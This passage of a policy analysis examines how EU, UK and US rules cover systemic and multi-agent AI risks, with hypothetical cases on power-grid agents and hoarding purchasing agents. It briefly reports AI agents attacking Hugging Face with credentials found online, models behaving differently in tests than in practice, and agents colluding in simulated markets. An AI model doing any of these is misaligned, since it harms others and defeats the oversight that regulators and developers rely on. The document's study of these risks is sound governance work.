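Coverage depends heavily on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three readings and conclude that a risk probably counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If a leading model makes it much easier to build a biological weapon and older models don't, the extra risk is specific to the leading model. But if old and new hiring models both wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, the risk isn't specific, although a widely shared old model could reject the same people at every employer that uses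 it. Hacker and colleagues also warn that a model could drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if just as many people still use it.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, tell a company to restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

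### Which duties reach interactions?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, 24 providers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. (Gardhouse and colleagues describe compliance with the Code as giving a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. In the text of Article 55, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces it, companies may use a code to demonstrate compliance, but only European standards give them that presumption.)

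Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A single model could cause any of these. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources. They must test how a model behaves when it uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps, so testing only single answers is not enough. The Code also suggests safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify them and protocols for their communication, but each developer decides whether to adopt them.

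The rules for high-risk systems address interactions more directly. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Providers must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed these rules because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. This amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

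The Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it can't slow the loop in which rival states adopt military AI faster and faster. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and an internal research model did most of the work, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered them. The Commission could reply that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and that these agents had broken into a real company. It is unclear who would win.

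### Does the Digital Services Act do better?

The DSA starts with the size of a service. Under Article 33, its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess four kinds of systemic risk at least once a year:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
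- harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing, including gender-based violence.

Platforms have to consider how their recommendation algorithms contribute to these risks, and whether others exploit the service automatically, for instance with bots. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by changing an algorithm or cooperating with other platforms, even if their technology is old and simple. This requirement suits the feedback loop between recommendations and users' choices, where the harm depends on how millions of people respond.

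Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. They compare both laws with their own framework, which combines the criteria of scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity with four levels at which the risk can arise:

- **One model.** Many services rely on the same model and inherit its errors.
- **Several models.** Separate models fail together, perhaps because their developers used similar data, or several agents cause harm in parallel.
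- **A model and a platform.** The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, and the social network X, which had built it in, spread them widely.
- **A model and an institution.** A police force uses a model that learned from biased records, and its patrols then follow the same bias.

They test the laws on three kinds of harm. The results under the AI Act depend largely on whether better models make each harm worse.

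| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act's systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered by name | Probably covered, though studies disagree on whether more advanced models are more biased |
| False information that AI makes up | Covered if it appears on a very large platform or search engine | Doubtful, because better models make up less |
| Damage to the climate and environment | Not named, but may count as harm to health or fundamental rights | Covered, in Hacker and colleagues' view, because advanced models use the most resources |

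The second row shows the problem most clearly. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, 40% of GPT-3.5's references were false, compared with 29% of GPT-4's. The newer model was more reliable, so the risk of false references was hardly specific to it. Yet if people trusted it more and used it ten times as often, they would receive about seven times as many false references.

The DSA has weaknesses too. It lists systemic risks without defining the term, and critics fear this leaves too much to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. It also covers an AI model only when a very large platform or search engine uses it. In that case, the AI Act presumes the platform's DSA risk assessment covers the model too, unless significant new risks appear. Hacker and colleagues think this works only if the assessment examines how the model and the platform amplify each other.

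The DSA best fits the third of the four levels. A platform can study both its recommendations and its built-in model because it controls them. Neither law requires anyone to study separate companies' models together.

### Who decides what counts as systemic?

Carey argues that the AI Act turns uncertainty about AI into an uncertain legal category. The Act classifies a model as either posing systemic risk or not, but it gives little guidance on what the risk consists of and leaves developers to decide much of that themselves. He also argues that the Act overlooks some risks from the systems people build from models. It addresses systemic risk in the model, but the harm may appear only in a finished system, which escapes the strict rules if its use isn't on the high-risk list.

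The Code leaves similar room for judgement, because it calls for measures that are "appropriate" or match the "state of the art". If two developers each found that their own agents colluded in 5% of simulated markets, one might release its model and the other might not. Both could comply if they justified their decisions.

A precise list would have its own disadvantages. One written in 2021 would probably have left out AI agents, and developers usually know more about their models than officials do. Hacker and colleagues say financial regulation has precise technical definitions, but the EU law they quote refers to a disruption with "serious negative consequences" for the economy, which is hardly more exact. Banking supervisors have an advantage mainly because they can collect figures on capital and loans and check banks' claims against them.

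The Commission's AI Office would need comparable expertise to challenge a developer's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on safety and enforcement. The office pays its senior technical specialists $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

### Two compliant agents and a blackout

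A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work when two systems that are each safe alone cause harm together. Firm A sells an AI agent that controls batteries on a power network, and Firm B sells one that controls wind farms. Each agent corrects 60% of any voltage deviation, using a measurement that is one step old. As in the earlier calculation with delayed measurements, the voltage settles when one agent acts alone, but the combined 120% correction makes it swing more and more widely. Safety switches cut power to a town for one night, and a patient on a home ventilator dies.

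For the sake of the example, both agents count as high-risk systems, both passed every required test, and the blackout happens after the postponed rules have taken effect.

#### Who must assess the danger?

Each firm has to consider foreseeable interactions with other systems. Firm A could foresee that other controllers would share the network, but it has no right to learn how strongly B's agent reacts. The Act requires companies to share information along a value chain, for example when a model's developer informs a firm that builds an agent with it. A and B share a network but don't belong to the same value chain.

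If one network company uses both agents, it has the best chance of noticing the swings. The Act requires such deployers to monitor a system and suspend it if they see a serious risk. If two companies each use one agent, nobody has a duty to examine both together. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk or responsibility for it. They add that companies that supply only the tools an agent uses fall outside the Act's main categories.

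#### Who must report it?

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). A one-night blackout is probably reversible, so the ten-day limit for the patient's death would apply here.

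The Commission published draft guidelines on this duty in September 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes an incident through a single event. They want the guidelines to recognise harm that arises when AI systems interact or that builds up over many events. Under the draft's approach, A and B might each check their own agent, find nothing wrong and blame the other.

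The Act itself is broader than the draft guidelines they describe. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so an agent can be involved in one even if it worked as designed. Guidelines can't change that wording, but companies are likely to follow them. The final version was due to apply from August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, but Gardhouse and colleagues could still cite only the draft in mid-2026. The reporting duty was also due to start in August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the main rules for these, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

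Better guidelines would not solve the whole problem. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash as examples of harmful interaction, but setting fuel prices and trading futures are not on the list of high-risk uses. Companies would therefore not have to report either event under Article 73, however broadly the Commission interpreted causation.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report incidents. Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. Anyone can complain to a national authority, EU law protects whistleblowers, and a panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to risks from general-purpose models.

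Even if both firms reported the blackout, their reports could go to different authorities. The AI Office would supervise A's agent if A built it on its own general-purpose model, while a national authority would supervise B's agent if B used another company's model. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident, so an official there might connect the two reports. Each firm must investigate its own system, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to combine the two firms' records, which is the only way to find the 120%.

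#### Who must pay?

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to sue, so the patient's family would have to rely on other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, is the most promising. Under it, courts deciding whether a product is defective have to consider how other products, including connected ones, can foreseeably affect it. If two companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from either.

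The family would still have to show that at least one agent was defective. Firm A could answer that its agent was safe with every controller it knew about. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the company can try to rebut the presumption. The directive also doesn't compensate purely financial losses, such as a factory's lost sales or the higher prices that drivers pay when pricing programs stop competing.

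Insurance may not cover AI-related liabilities. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several business insurers, including AIG, want to exclude them from their policies. If the insurers succeed, a small firm that loses in court may be unable to pay damages.

### When many banks use the same supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, directly addresses one kind of connection, shared technology suppliers. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers and consider whether they rely too heavily on any one of them. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. For example, if 60 of 100 banks use the same cloud provider, supervisors can see this in the combined registers but might miss it if they checked each bank separately.

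European supervisors can designate a technology supplier to banks as critical and inspect it. They also consider how easily customers could replace it. Their first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors may therefore oversee Amazon but not Anthropic, which supplies the model.

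Similar rules for "critical third parties" took effect in Britain in January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten financial stability, and it designated none in the first year.

Both regimes mainly address breakdowns, cyberattacks and loss of service. They don't cover a model that works perfectly and advises millions of customers to sell at the same moment. Other EU rules require exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, which can interrupt a sell-off whatever its cause. The Financial Stability Board found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI, and its recommendations are not binding.

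### Do American laws look beyond the single developer?

California and New York have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the strictest duties in these laws depend on characteristics of the developer, such as its size. That avoids the difficult question of which uses are high-risk, but Firms A and B would probably be too small for those duties to apply.

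California's largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition can cover harm that a model causes in combination with other software, as long as the model materially contributed. But the harm must arise from a single incident, so the law doesn't cover damage that builds up through many small ones. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, which gives outsiders a clearer route than the EU's draft guidelines do.

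At the federal level, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help each company supervise its own models, but one company's auditor has no access to the agents that its models interact with elsewhere.

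## How could regulators detect and limit harmful interactions?

In the blackout example, nobody could find the cause without both firms' records. A regulator who wants to detect such combinations in advance therefore needs ways to bring together information from separate companies.

### Maps, stress tests and simulations

Regulators could map which firms depend on which models. Firms would report the models, cloud services and tools they rely on, and the regulator would combine the answers, as EU financial supervisors already do with technology contracts. The map would show which supplier's failure could stop many firms at once. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank concluded from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical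 software.

A map of which firms use which AI models can make the firms look more independent than they are. Suppose four of ten hospitals use model A, three use B and three use C. If B and C run in the same cloud region, one outage there could cut off all six hospitals that use them, but the hospitals may not know this because only the suppliers know where the models run. A map can also exaggerate the danger, for example if the four hospitals use A only to draft emails. Maps also go out of date quickly when software sends each request to whichever model is cheapest at the time.

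Joint stress tests examine how firms' responses to a shock would affect one another. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell £1 billion of bonds after a shock, and each expects its sale to lower the price by 1%. If the effects add up, the price falls by 10%, and some funds may have to sell more. A regulator can identify these further sales by telling the funds the combined result and asking what they would do next.

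In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said the Bank had experience with tests of this kind and that AI made them more important. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running scenarios and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

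The firms hold the information needed for a joint test, but the people who answer for them may not know what their AI agents would do. The regulator could include the agents themselves in the test, but the results might not show how they would behave in practice. Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations, and a developer might update the model a month after the test.

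Simulations require less cooperation from firms. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which involves the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, lets language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers plan to compare the models with simple rule-based traders, find out what makes the models act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour.

A simulated market can mislead if language models stand in for human traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models paid more attention than people to an asset's underlying value and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Using them to simulate a mostly human market could therefore underestimate the risk of a bubble. The difference matters less if the real traders are also language models, but researchers would still have to guess what instructions those models' owners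 had given them.

### Pooling incident reports

Suppose 20 firms each have an unexplained burst of orders on about one day in 100. If the causes are unrelated, four or more firms should have a burst on the same day only about once in 64 years. A regulator who received all 20 firms' reports would recognise such a day as a warning, whereas each firm would see only an ordinary glitch.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Reports of near-misses are useful because serious harm may be too rare to reveal a pattern. But firms may hesitate to report mistakes that hurt nobody, and a stricter rule can increase the number of reported incidents even when no more are occurring.

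Another weakness of databases built from news reports is that their hazard counts could rise just because officials give more speeches. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classified coverage of Breeden's speech as a hazard because the harm she described was plausible, although none had occurred.

### Measuring correlation without client data

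Platforms that run AI agents for investors can't freely share their clients' trades with regulators. But Kohli, whose simulation of AI-managed savings appeared earlier, shows that a regulator can use totals alone to estimate how similarly the agents trade.

Each platform first rescales every client's daily trading so that purchases count as positive, sales count as negative, and each client's numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then adds up its clients' numbers, and the platforms combine their totals. For N agents,

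average squared total = N + N × (N − 1) × average correlation

If 1,000 agents each buy or sell one unit independently, their trades mostly cancel, and the average squared total is 1,000. If the average correlation between their trades is 0.3, the average squared total is 300,700. Dividing 1,000² by 300,700 gives 3.3, so the agents provide about as much variety as three independent traders.

The platforms can even hide their own totals from the regulator. If one platform adds a secret random number to its total and another subtracts the same number from its own, the regulator can't work out either total but still gets the correct sum. Kohli's method also adds random noise to the final sum to protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting he tested, the noise typically changed the estimate by only 0.2%.

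However, the estimate needs a long record. Its typical error after T trading days is about √(2/T), which is 32% after a month and 5% after three years. The method is therefore better at finding a lasting similarity than one that has just appeared.

Correlation may also be the wrong thing to measure. In 240 simulated markets, Kohli found that the correlation between agents' trades barely predicted how severe later market-wide falls would be, and AI companies' market shares didn't predict it at all. A "fragility index" worked better. It rises when agents' combined trades are larger, the market is more volatile, or trades move prices more strongly, and it explained 56% of the variation in severe falls across markets he had set aside for testing. But Kohli derived the index from the same model that generated those markets, so it may work less well in real markets.

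### Slowing: circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. Exchanges and trading firms later reviewed the pauses and judged that they had calmed the market without causing harm.

But a circuit breaker can also speed up a price fall before it halts trading. If trading stops at −5% and the price is already at −4%, an investor who needs cash today has a reason to sell at once, which brings the halt closer. The expectation of a halt may therefore raise the feedback loop's gain until the halt itself cuts it to zero. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this problem in 1994.

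China's experience in January 2016 fits this explanation. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule worsened the fall, but the small gap between the limits gave sellers little time and a strong reason to sell before trading stopped for the day.

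Breeden suggested that central banks explore similar guardrails for AI, including "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule. A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to recognise their orders, which supervisors lack. It could also remove buyers just when sellers needed them. Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has warned that AI agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

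A regulator could instead cap how much AI agents trade in total on a busy day. In Kohli's simulation, a strict cap reduced severe agent-caused market falls by 59%, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days. A loose cap reduced them by 27% and restricted trading on one day in ten.

### Separating: fewer connections and spare systems

Regulators can also limit how far a failure spreads. They could cap the share of a market that one AI supplier may serve, restrict which systems an agent can change, or require firms to keep a backup that doesn't depend on their usual supplier.

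A limit on market share helps most when the fault lies inside one model. In Kohli's experiment with false information, the largest fall was more than a third smaller when the affected company served 40% of agents instead of about 80%. But customers of a smaller supplier may pay more for a worse service, and the limit does little against a fault that all suppliers share.

Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. One institution could also take over another's basic services in an emergency, as in Ukraine's Power Banking programme.

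Banks can take on a failed bank's customers only if they have spare capacity. If one of ten equally large banks fails and the other nine share its customers, each has 11% more work. If three fail, the other seven each have 43% more. A bank with 20% spare capacity would cope in the first case but might fail in the second, which would leave even more customers for the rest. Regulators would therefore have to decide how many simultaneous failures the banks should prepare for, and the banks would have to pay for capacity that they seldom use.

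### Diversifying: which differences matter?

Kohli's simulation also tested whether making agents less alike would help. In each case, agents managed 5% of the market. The table shows each measure's effect on the severe market falls that agents caused and on clients' risk-adjusted returns.

| Measure | Severe agent-caused falls | Clients' adjusted return, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
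| Spread each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Vary the settings of agents' selling rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap agents' total trading moderately on busy days | −35% | 0.00 |
| Combine these three measures | −63% | +0.36 |
| Replace the dominant AI company with ten equal ones | 0% | +0.03 |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's opinions | +12% | −2.26 |

The combination worked well partly because its measures supported one another. Once agents sold more slowly and at different times, the cap took effect on fewer than 1% of days. The combination's effect on clients' returns varied widely when Kohli changed his assumptions, so he claims only that it had no measurable cost for them.

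The best measure also depended on why the agents sold. When they sold because prices had become more volatile, varying their settings reduced severe falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slowing their trading. When they sold because a client's losses had passed a limit, slowing their trading reduced severe falls by 34%, while varying their settings made no clear difference. A regulator who knew only which models the agents used could easily choose the wrong measure.

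If the rules vary, two clients with the same savings and risk tolerance might receive different protection, a drawback that Kohli's average figures don't reflect. One client's agent would sell after a 12% loss and the other's after an 18% loss. The platform would have to explain to the second client why market stability justified the difference.

### Identifying: names and records for agents

An agent identifier, like a car's number plate, could be used to trace an agent to its owner. It could also record the agent's model and version, and what the owner has allowed it to do. A digital signature would make the identifier hard to forge. If agents also kept logs of their actions, investigators could find out whether a hundred unusual events came from a hundred owners, one owner or one faulty version of a model.

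The FCA plans to work with AI companies and other regulators on a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to The Legal 500. On payments, Breeden asks how a customer can securely authorise an agent that makes many purchases.

Such a system can take years to build. American stock market regulators needed nearly five months to publish their findings on the Flash Crash. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to create a common record of all orders, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. The records also need accurate clocks. If two firms' clocks differ by a second, investigators can't tell which of their trades came first, and some of the most important events in the Flash Crash took only seconds.

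Identifiers work only if other services refuse agents that lack them, which may exclude small developers and people who need anonymity. Identifiers can also point to the wrong party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials they had found online, and a system that trusted those credentials would have attributed the attack to their rightful owner. A log of the agents' actions would have been more informative, but someone would have to review it, and METR's investigators already needed AI to get through the transcripts of that attack.

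### Assigning: who pays when several parties contribute?

Courts often ask whether harm would have happened without the defendant's action. That test works for the two firms in the blackout example, because neither agent would have caused the blackout alone, but it fails for larger groups. In the earlier calculation, twenty agents caused growing swings because their combined correction exceeded 100%. Removing any one agent would still have left it at 114%, so every owner could truthfully say that the swings would have grown without its agent.

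Courts have sometimes found ways around this problem. In 1980, California's Supreme Court heard the case of a woman harmed before birth by a drug that many companies made. She could not prove which company had made the pills her mother took, so the court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule could divide the cost of a blackout according to each agent's share of the total correction, if the logs recorded it.

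Dividing liability between firms can weaken their incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a blackout would cost $10 million, and either of two firms could prevent it for $6 million. If they split the damages equally, each would expect to pay $5 million, so neither would take the precaution. If each had to pay the full $10 million, both would have a reason to act, but they might spend $12 million between them. It may be better to make the network company responsible if it can test the two firms' agents together for $1 million.

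Regulators have so far paid more attention to responsibility within firms than between them. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned in an earlier speech that heads of trading would have to answer for AI strategies that went wrong. This gives managers a reason to supervise their firm's agents, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between firms. Breeden lists liability for agents' mistaken or fraudulent payments among the questions regulators and industry still have to answer.

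### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for deciding when to use these measures. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should adapt as they learn, and should use thresholds for action that suit complex systems.

Kolt and colleagues compare early action with closing borders in a pandemic, which helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease is. By the time the evidence is good, the disease may already have spread too far. A critic can reply that acting on poor information will often mean stopping something harmless. Kolt and colleagues accept that precautionary rules can sacrifice real benefits, but argue that delay does much more damage when harm multiplies.

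How sure regulators should be before acting depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose a regulator suspects that a fault is spreading between AI systems. Stopping it would cost $5 million, and finding out for certain would take eight weeks. If the suspicion is right and the damage stays at $1 million a week, waiting costs $8 million plus the $5 million to stop the fault. Acting at once is then cheaper on average only if the suspicion has at least a 38% chance of being right. If the weekly damage instead starts at $1 million and doubles each week, eight weeks of damage cost $255 million, and a 2% chance is enough.

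The regulator needs to know which kind of fault it faces, which may be the hardest thing to find out early. Early action can also do damage that multiplies. If a regulator told every bank to switch off a suspect model on the same day, it could cause the simultaneous failure it wanted to prevent. The argument for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest for measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as a temporary limit on how fast agents can act.

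Acting on a large scale also means relying less on people to check each decision. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks, and Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. An automated checker would need to make different mistakes from the agents it checks, which is hard to ensure when leading models share so many errors.

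Kolt and colleagues find that the main AI rules already allow for change. The American standards agency NIST calls its risk framework a "living document", and the EU can amend parts of the AI Act without passing a new law. Most such rules don't specify what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues regard this openness as an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But it also makes it harder for companies to predict what the rules will require. Rules that are easy to change can also be abolished easily. For example, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

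### Rules for groups of agents

In *Agents in a Tangled Bank*, Torrance and Tomlinson argue that laws should deal with the whole system in which AI agents operate, as well as with each agent. They draw on environmental law and on how the law treats other independent actors, including companies and animals.

American water law has a rule that applies to a whole system. If a river is too polluted, the state has to calculate how much of a pollutant the river can take each day and divide that amount among the sources. A factory can therefore break the rules with a discharge that would be harmless on its own. A similar rule for the twenty agents could limit their total correction to, say, 80%, which would allow each of them 4%. But the amount of trading that a market can absorb may change within minutes, much faster than a river's limit does.

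In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose rules that apply while the agents are running. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn goals its developer did not intend, and agents that behave well alone may still collude. They would therefore use a "governance graph" to specify who can take which actions, what monitors can observe, what penalties or rewards follow, and how to record and review the evidence.

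Regulators aim to make obeying the rules the agent's best choice. In the pricing market described earlier, collusion was worth $12 per period to each firm. If monitors detect collusion 20% of the time, the fine has to exceed $60 to make collusion unprofitable. If they detect it only 5% of the time, the fine has to exceed $240.

A companion paper tested the idea on language models that chose how much to supply in simulated markets. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without governance and in about 6% of those with the graph. A written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. The result suggests that penalties can reduce collusion even when instructions don't, but the experimenters controlled the whole market. A real authority would need access to the agents' records and the power to fine their owners.

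Whether anyone has such power depends on where the agents meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings:

- **One organisation runs every agent.** An insurer whose agents process claims can test them together and stop them all.
- **Several organisations share agreed rules.** The operator of an online marketplace can set conditions for every agent that trades there, but it can't inspect their owners' other systems.
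- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority exists, and the remaining controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

Reid and colleagues' scheme helps to show where new powers would help most, though they don't recommend policies. An insurer already has the means and the incentive to control its own agents, but on the open internet there may be nobody who can act, even after the danger is obvious.

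### Would companies just move the risk elsewhere?

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that rules based on risk categories often shift harm instead of removing it. Companies respond to a rule by splitting a system into parts that each fall below a threshold, moving work to another country, or passing the risk to their customers. They may comply with every requirement while the total harm stays the same.

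Paz offers reasoning but no measurements. Texas provides a real example, where a pause on grid connections gave developers a reason to build private gas plants. A rule can still reduce total harm despite such effects. If it prevents 100 units of harm and 60 reappear elsewhere, the net reduction is 40, but a regulator who measures only the area the rule covers would report 100.

Paz would have regulators map the incentives of everyone involved, simulate how they might respond to a proposed rule, and revise the rule after seeing what they do. Companies can adapt to each revision, so regulators would have to keep revising it indefinitely. This approach should work better when a rule limits the total effect of all agents, because splitting one agent into ten doesn't change their combined orders.

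Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests a different objection. They give the companies that develop and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and they prefer defences close to where the harm would occur. A hospital or bank would then be responsible for its own use of AI, and nobody would have to define a systemic risk. This approach is easier to enforce and suits most accidents, but it works badly for the twenty agents because each owner could show that its own use was safe.

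New authorities might also duplicate the work of existing ones. The FCA told Parliament in October that it wasn't asking for new powers over AI and would first make full use of those it had, working with the competition, communications and data-protection regulators where their responsibilities overlap. But its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, acknowledged that AI tools that give general information instead of personal advice fall outside financial regulation, and that Parliament might eventually have to reconsider this. If millions of people followed the same general information, it could affect the market as much as regulated advice does. A small office that combined the existing regulators' data might find such gaps without issuing a second set of rules.

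### When purchasing agents hoard the same part

To compare the measures, suppose 100 manufacturers buy the same electronic part from one factory. Each uses 100 parts a week, and the factory makes exactly 10,000 a week. A fire then stops production for a week, so every delivery arrives a week late.

Eighty of the manufacturers use AI purchasing agents. When deliveries slow by a week, each agent protects its owner by ordering extra stock worth 1.2 weeks of use. Together the agents order 9,600 extra parts, which take the factory 0.96 weeks to make. This delays deliveries by another 0.96 weeks, and the agents order more. Each added delay is 0.96 times the previous one (a loop gain of 0.96), so a one-week delay eventually grows to 25 weeks. If each round takes a week, the delay reaches about nine weeks after ten rounds.

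No agent is faulty, and a manufacturer that checked its own agent would probably approve of its caution. The factory sees the problem first, because its order book shows customers ordering far more than usual. It can also act first, by limiting each customer to 110% of its past purchases. The agents can then order at most 800 extra parts a week, so after ten weeks the delay is at most 1.8 weeks.

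The limit does little harm to the factory, but it hurts new and growing customers. It has to depend on past purchases, because if the factory filled only half of each order, the agents would learn to order twice as much.

The factory may prefer not to act because a long order book looks good to its investors. A public authority would then have to intervene, and its tools differ greatly in effect.

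| Measure | Delay after ten weeks | Eventual delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 weeks | 25 weeks | Production stops at firms that run out of parts |
| Agents reduce their extra stock from 1.2 to 0.5 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 1.7 weeks | Firms have less protection if a real shortage lasts |
| Agents reconsider their stock only once every five weeks | 2.9 weeks | 25 weeks | Firms react late to real changes in demand |
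| Agents use different rules that still average 1.2 weeks | 9 weeks | 25 weeks | Firms pay for new software and gain nothing |

Slowing the agents gives the authority more time but leaves the loop gain unchanged. Diversifying them doesn't work because the total depends on their average response. Reducing that response does work. It may also be simple if agent identifiers show that most of the 80 manufacturers use the same purchasing software, because the authority could then ask one software company to change one setting.

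Without identifiers, the authority would have to contact the manufacturers one by one. It might also have to give them permission to agree on smaller orders. They might hesitate otherwise, because competition law generally forbids rivals to coordinate their purchases. Pooled incident reports would help only after somebody had run out of parts, because nothing counts as an incident before then.

Lawsuits would come last. A manufacturer whose production stopped could sue the other 79 that had used agents, but each had added only about 1% to the factory's orders, and the shortage would have happened without any one of them.
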